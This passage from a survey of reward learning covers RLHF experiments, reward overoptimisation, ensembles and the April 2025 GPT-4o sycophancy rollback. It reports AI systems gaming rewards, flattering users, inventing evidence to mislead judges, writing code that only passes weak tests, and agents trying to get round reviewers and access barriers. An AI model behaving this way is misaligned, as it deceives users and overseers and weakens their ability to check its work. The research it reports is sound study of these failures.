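The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Most of these customers had written their prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests,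 and its training made it worse at some established language tasks. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered most of that loss.

### Helpful and harmless assistants

Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For about 118,000 comparisons, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. For another 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response.

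A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, since the two can conflict. The most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery, for example, is also the most harmful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and larger models did so more reliably. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant very helpful and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone. They also preferred its responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against assuming that this would hold on real tasks.

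The training made small models worse at standard language tests. But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without worked examples, and did about as well as before on questions asked with them. This mattered commercially because developers of large models didn't have to give up performance to get a better-behaved assistant.

For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues also retrained the reward model and policy roughly weekly on comparisons of the latest policies' responses. Crowdworkers preferred the models trained this way, but the crowdworkers had probably improved over the same period. To separate the effects, the researchers ran another experiment that held the amount of data constant.

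### Scoring progress in a simulated house

Comparing whole attempts works well for text, because two responses can answer the same prompt. Whole attempts are harder to compare when an agent moves around and talks to people, because two five-minute interactions may have little in common. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoided this problem by comparing different moments of the same interaction.

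In one experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D house received instructions from a person, such as to put a roll of tissue in the bath. The agent had first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when it made progress (picking up the roll) or went backwards (dropping it on the floor). They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

The reward model gives every moment $t$ a utility $U_t$, based on everything seen and said so far. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula with two moments in place of two responses: if a rater marked progress between them, the later one should have the higher utility, and if the rater marked a mistake, the earlier one should. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

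$$r_t = U_{t+1}-U_t,$$

so its total reward over an episode is the final utility minus the initial one. If picking up the roll raises the utility from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.5. It loses the 0.5 again if it drops the roll and the utility falls back to 0.2. It can't collect reward by picking up and dropping the roll over and over, which is a common way to exploit rewards for intermediate steps.

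The researchers trained the agent by replaying recorded instructions and letting it respond freely. The person in the recording couldn't react, so the agent couldn't learn to ask a question and use the answer. But when people instructed the trained agent live, they judged 89% of its attempts successful, a little over nine-tenths of the success rate of people in the same role. It did significantly better than an agent with the same architecture trained only by imitation. In a separate test on 162 difficult situations, it also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size. Its gains were larger for moving things than for answering questions.

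Repeating the procedure helped further. The researchers tested this mainly on tower building, where they collected feedback on the improved agent and trained a new one. After two rounds, raters judged that the agent succeeded more often than people did.

### The same kind of judge before and after training

In most of these experiments, people gave the feedback that trained the reward model, and similar people then judged the result.

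| Experiment | Human judgements used for training | Judge of the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | The task's hidden reward |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Labellers hired and trained for the project |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Mostly the labellers who had supplied the training data |
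| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers hired for the project |
| Abramson and colleagues | 5.1 million marks | People instructing the agent live |

However, a policy can improve its win rate by learning the judges' mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward links whether or not they work. The policy then produces more links, and crowdworkers who don't click on them will rate it more highly.

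Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. So the policy had not merely learned the tastes of particular individuals. But the second group came from the same agencies, and if neither group checks facts, asking both will not detect false claims.

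In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues later defined their own judgement as the standard and compared their labellers with it. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Anthropic deliberately let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

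Tests with known answers can expose mistakes that judges share. Anthropic's reward model chose the better response in 86% of a separate set of examples, but it was confidently wrong about three of them. In each case, one response admitted ignorance and the other was fluent and misleading. In the worst case, a question about how American presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred a false answer to an admission of ignorance. The false answer claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them to win, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. Part of the reason may be that people wrote these examples, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models.

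InstructGPT shows the same gap between preference and accuracy. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3, but that version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The larger versions of InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on the test.

Scoring agents with a program is a more independent test, but only of things the program can measure. Abramson and colleagues used programs to score six simple skills, such as counting objects or placing one next to another. The agent trained on human feedback beat the imitation agent on all six, although the programs were not used in its training. They then trained another agent directly on the programs' scores. It did well on the six skills but poorly when people gave it ordinary instructions.

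### Other kinds of feedback

Most of this work relied on comparisons because people find them easier than scores. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, asked whether other kinds of feedback would train agents better. They used ten simulated tasks, mostly involving robots or driving, and generated six kinds of feedback by computer:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
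- comparisons between two clips;
- demonstrations by an expert agent;
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a given clip;
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions;
- preferences between two such groups.

The researchers trained each reward model on about 10,000 examples, used it to train agents with a standard algorithm, and scored the agents with the hidden true reward. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best on one swimming task. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback worked as well as comparisons or better. Descriptions were also less affected than ratings or comparisons when the researchers added random errors to the feedback.

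These results give a reason to test other kinds of feedback with real people, but they don't show that people should switch to descriptions. The simulated descriptions contained average rewards calculated from the true reward, which a human rater would not know. Equal numbers of examples also don't require equal effort, because a person can compare two clips in seconds but may need much longer to demonstrate a task.

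Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well agents would do. Agents came close to expert performance with a weakly correlated reward in one task, but did badly with a strongly correlated one in another. Razin and colleagues found a similar result for accuracy. Averaging the six kinds of reward model did as well as the best single kind on one task and no better than average on another.

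Another option is to have a language model make the comparisons by following written instructions. Metz and colleagues recommend exploring this because human labels are hard to collect in large numbers. To compare AI feedback fairly with human feedback, an experimenter would keep the prompts, responses and starting policy the same and change only the labeller. The experimenter would then need to evaluate the resulting policies using people or a test with known answers. If the labelling model also did the evaluation, any bias it had, such as a preference for long answers, would favour the policy that had learned that bias.

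The language experiments also leave open whether a separate reward model is necessary. All three came before direct preference optimisation, which does not use one. A controlled test would give both methods the same starting policy and the same comparisons. The experimenter would also have to choose whether to let the reward model score new responses to unlabelled prompts, as it did when InstructGPT was trained. Allowing this tests the methods as developers might use them, while forbidding it comes closer to testing only their loss functions.

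Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can usefully score kinds of material it was not trained on. Their larger reward model had learned only from Reddit summaries, but it agreed with labellers about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* agent shows that such scores can also become unreliable as an agent's behaviour changes.

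### Agents that use tools over many steps

InstructGPT received one reward per response. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take from ten to more than 100 turns, each with its own tool calls, before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering experiment in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. Several common training algorithms give every token in such a run the same credit. If the agent makes a fatal mistake on turn 3 and then works flawlessly, these algorithms discourage the good work as much as the mistake.

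One remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step and not just the outcome. Abramson and colleagues did something similar in the simulated house, but the labels for a process reward model are harder to get. A rater can see a robot drop a roll of tissue, but it is much harder to tell whether opening a particular file on turn 12 brought an agent closer to fixing a bug. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 explicitly try to deal with the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

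We can measure what a step contributed by going back to the moment before it, trying an alternative, and letting the agent finish from there. Suppose the agent succeeds in seven of ten continuations after opening a file and in four of ten after running a search instead. The estimated contribution of opening the file, relative to searching, is then 0.3. Zhang proves that this estimate is correct on average if both branches start from exactly the same state and continue under the same conditions. Restoring the conversation alone isn't enough, because files, websites and other parts of the environment may have changed.

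Records of past runs can mislead even about whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example. In a version with two tools, an agent uses tool A when a server is up and tool B when it is down, each half the time, and always succeeds, but the log doesn't record the server's state. The log would be the same if A always works and B works only when the server is down, which makes A the better tool, or if B always works and A works only when the server is up, which makes B better. Training a process reward model on this log therefore can't establish which tool deserves more credit.

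Abramson and colleagues warn of a different mistake by people who label steps. Raters tend to judge what is happening at that moment, which could make an agent short-sighted. It may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. For a software agent, deleting a faulty module before rewriting it could look like a setback.

Zhang's survey of work up to July 2026 includes 56 methods for assigning credit, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents that act over many turns. It doesn't rank them, because the experiments differ too much to compare their results. Many of these methods start from a verifiable reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. Success then no longer depends on a labeller's tastes, but the tests may not check what the user wanted.

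## Experiments in which agents exploited the learned reward

When researchers stopped collecting new comparisons, or let the policy drift far from its starting point, the learned reward often kept rising while the agent's real performance fell.

### A frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without seeing the score. In the main version, each agent first imitated an expert player and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips under two seconds long. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. While the agent trained, the program compared clips of its latest behaviour after every 100,000 steps of play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged dataset.

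The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the start, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games the agent found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the timing of the learned rewards. These matched the score fairly well over long stretches of play but less well over short ones, and in some games an agent can exploit rewards that come slightly too early or too late.

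Nothing corrects a frozen reward model when an agent finds such a loophole. If feedback continues, the loophole soon appears in the clips chosen for comparison because the agent uses it more and more. The labeller ranks those clips low, and the next update reduces their reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, though performance sometimes dropped temporarily during ordinary training too, especially when the labels contained errors. Correction through feedback also depends on a labeller who recognises bad behaviour, which the labelling program could always do because it had access to the score.

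### Measuring overoptimisation

Because paying people to judge a language model's responses throughout training is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

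The experiments optimized against the proxy reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, while best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In one best-of-$n$ example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored the tornado sentence 0.90 and "A sponge" 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48.

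Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found by trial and error that two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants $a$ and $b$, which differ between the two methods, describe the early gains and the later losses. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

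Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, which puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. With the made-up values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling gives these results:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
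|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 responses is then no better than choosing the best of six.

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, and $b$ shrank as the proxy grew. The KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with $a/b$, so a small change in $b$ moves the peak a long way. If $a$ is 0.6, for example, cutting $b$ from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 55 and raises the gain at the peak from 0.82 to 1.48.

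More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data improved them, but going through the same data four times made no difference.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this result, which covers only two sizes, with earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards more.

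Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Responses that score 2 above the mean on the proxy will then, on average, score 1 above the mean on the gold model. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a better response.

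Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which they had left out of their other runs. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but left its gold score unchanged. It therefore had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they caution that this may depend on their settings.

Their formula suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose $k$ rounds of retraining divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal steps and the curve starts afresh at each step. Each step adds $(d/k)\,(a-b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

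$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The benefit of $k$ rounds over a single round is $b\,d\log k$, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It must fail for large $k$, because it implies that enough rounds could raise the score without limit.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. Among 30,000 sampled answers to the riddle, the one the proxy scored highest was about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the answer about a sponge. The experiment measures how far a policy departs from what the gold model scores highly, and those scores may be wrong.

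### More data and other training methods

Other teams have since found the same rise and fall with different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from another family.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can then gain at most

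$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy adds risk but cannot raise this limit. Comparisons also bring sharply diminishing returns. To double the limit, the logarithm must quadruple, which means going from roughly a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

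Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the best achievable gold score far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and have not yet tested the rule on policies that are being trained or with human preferences.

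Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on Reddit summaries. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. With weak penalties, most policies peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The largest model was more robust than the smallest, which deteriorated almost at once.

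Poor coverage in the preference data helps to explain this overoptimisation. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, A and B, and two labellers disagree about which is better. DPO's loss then depends only on the odds between A and B. If the starting policy gave them equal odds, a policy that gives each half the time fits the data perfectly. A policy that almost always gives a third response, C, which is absent from the data, fits just as well if A and B remain equally likely. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods did shift probability to unseen responses. Longer summaries were one symptom, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation.

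### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a policy that fools one may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and data order. They combined the scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

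$$R=\text{mean}-\lambda\times\text{variance}$$

Suppose four reward models give one response a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −1, while all five give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher plain average, 2.2 to 1.5. The second ranks higher if responses are compared by their lowest score, 1.5 to −1, or by the penalised average with $\lambda=0.5$, 1.5 to 0.92. Such conservative scoring is a practical form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed in theory.

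Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-$n$ sampling, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation and raised final gold scores by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

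Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases every member made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

### When people are misled

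In the gold-model experiments, the gold model's preferences were right by definition, so any failure meant that the proxy or policy had learned them badly. With real labellers, an agent can also go wrong by learning their preferences accurately. Ibarz and colleagues found this in *Pong* and *Breakout* when contractors replaced the program as labellers. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but it reinforces mistakes that people make consistently.

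Sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong, is one possible result. In 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- The assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Their comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text, and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it.
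- After answering a question, they faced the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.
- When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

To find out whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed the chance of being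 preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

The preference data rewarded both honesty and agreement with the user. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But best-of-$n$ sampling produced answers that were less truthful with this reward model than with the same model prompted as if the user had asked for the truth. This suggests that the reward model could distinguish truthful answers but did not always score them higher.

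Newer evidence supports part of this account. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, while every model with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this comparison alone cannot show that learning from preferences causes the behaviour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, also object that studies of sycophancy don't examine how people perceive the responses, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour. A model that abandons its answer may be flattering the user or reasonably unsure of the answer.

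Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder to spot. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning, without prompting or deliberately rewarding deception. The models either wrote programs or answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Human evaluators then judged responses to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a response came from before or after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per question. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

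For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's general preferences between chatbots, and the other from judgements of answers and arguments like those in the task. Correctness barely changed in any of the experiments, but approval rose and the judges made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses judged correct, before and after |
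|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

When the reward model was trained on task judgements, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle fallacies. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

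The programming experiment used no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that also passed the judges' own tests. A verifiable reward can therefore also produce misleading behaviour if its tests cover too little.

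The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and larger models might improve more at the tasks. The results still show that approval can rise without any improvement in correctness, and comparing approval before and after training would not reveal this. An existing detection method, a classifier based on a model's internal activity, had identified deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly but did no better than chance here. Wen and colleagues call for research on helping people evaluate such responses.

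### Testing reward models in advance

Developers would like to spot a bad reward model before training a policy on it. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test for this. It gives a reward model prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a better and a worse response, and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

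*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new prompts written by people, rather than prompts taken from the tests developers use to evaluate policies. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop may come from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of the test's 1,865 cases offer one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test correlate highly with performance in later use.

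Such a correlation helps developers discard poor reward models, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may still be a weak guide to choosing among good ones. Rafailov and colleagues studied the rewards implied by policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Among policies of the same size, they found no clear relation between the accuracy of the implied reward and the quality of the policy's summaries. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not necessarily make these models harder to exploit.

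A fixed test of a reward model can miss errors that a policy learns to exploit, because the test's responses are chosen in advance, while training keeps moving the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The proxy scored Gao and colleagues' tornado answer highest out of 100, so a test with only a few responses per prompt would probably not include anything like it. To catch such errors, developers can optimise against the reward model, for example by best-of-$n$ sampling, and then check the winning responses with people or against known answers. Known answers matter because the winning responses may be the ones that people find hardest to judge, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

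## Reward models in deployed systems

Companies that sell AI assistants still train them by reinforcement learning, but a model of human preferences is now only one possible source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, after the usual imitation stage. These signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it.

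### Which rewards developers use

Developers can compute signals like these in different ways:

- **Learned preference models** are the reward models described so far. Besides paid labellers' comparisons, they can learn from users' feedback, such as clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
- **Rubric graders** are language models that score a response against written criteria or principles. Developers can change the criteria without collecting new labels, but they depend on the grader to apply them properly.
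- **Verifiable rewards** come from a check, such as a program's tests or a known answer.

An agent can exploit a rubric or a check, just as it can exploit a learned reward model. On HealthBench Professional, a test that grades medical answers against a rubric, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, the deduction lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. The older GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points. HealthBench is a test, not a training reward, but training a policy on a similar rubric without the deduction would reward longer answers.

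Checks that involve measurement can reward luck. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that ran the same code repeatedly to get a low reading by chance. Its notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". If a program takes 100 milliseconds on average, and the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the lowest of eight readings will average about 93 milliseconds, although the program is no faster.

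OpenAI's 2025 account doesn't specify which signals come from learned models, written rules or checks, or how much weight each has. The training section of the Astra card is even less detailed. OpenAI writes there that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but doesn't state what earns a reward. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Astra depends on a learned reward.

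Wide deployment shows that companies can routinely use reinforcement learning with mixed rewards at scale. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training after the text-prediction stage. But popularity is weak evidence that the rewards match users' interests, because people may also like an assistant that flatters them.

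### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was.

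A made-up example shows how adding a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback:

| Response | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest response if feedback has less than a third of the weight, and flattery if it has more, even though neither signal changes.

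In OpenAI's usual pre-release checks, the update generally did well on fixed tests of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

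The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward. The experiments in which labellers judged a policy trained on their own comparisons had the same weakness.

After the release, GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday, 27 April, had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's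 use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

Controlled studies had found that when people compare responses, they partly favour agreement with the user. The GPT-4o case suggests that the same tendency can affect a commercial product, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs signal was responsible. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. But it also said that each of its changes "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI published no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which it would have needed to isolate the cause.

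### Tests of agents in 2026

By 2026, developers were also testing whether agents stayed within the limits of their tasks. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for reward hacking and the ability to commit sabotage. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training, according to *Reward Hacking*. Some of its published conclusions are broad judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

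OpenAI's card for Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026, gives more detailed figures, comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
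| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed all of these tests except the coding simulation to provoke failures, so the rates don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. It ran the first three without its usual safeguards and with the models set to reason for as long as possible.

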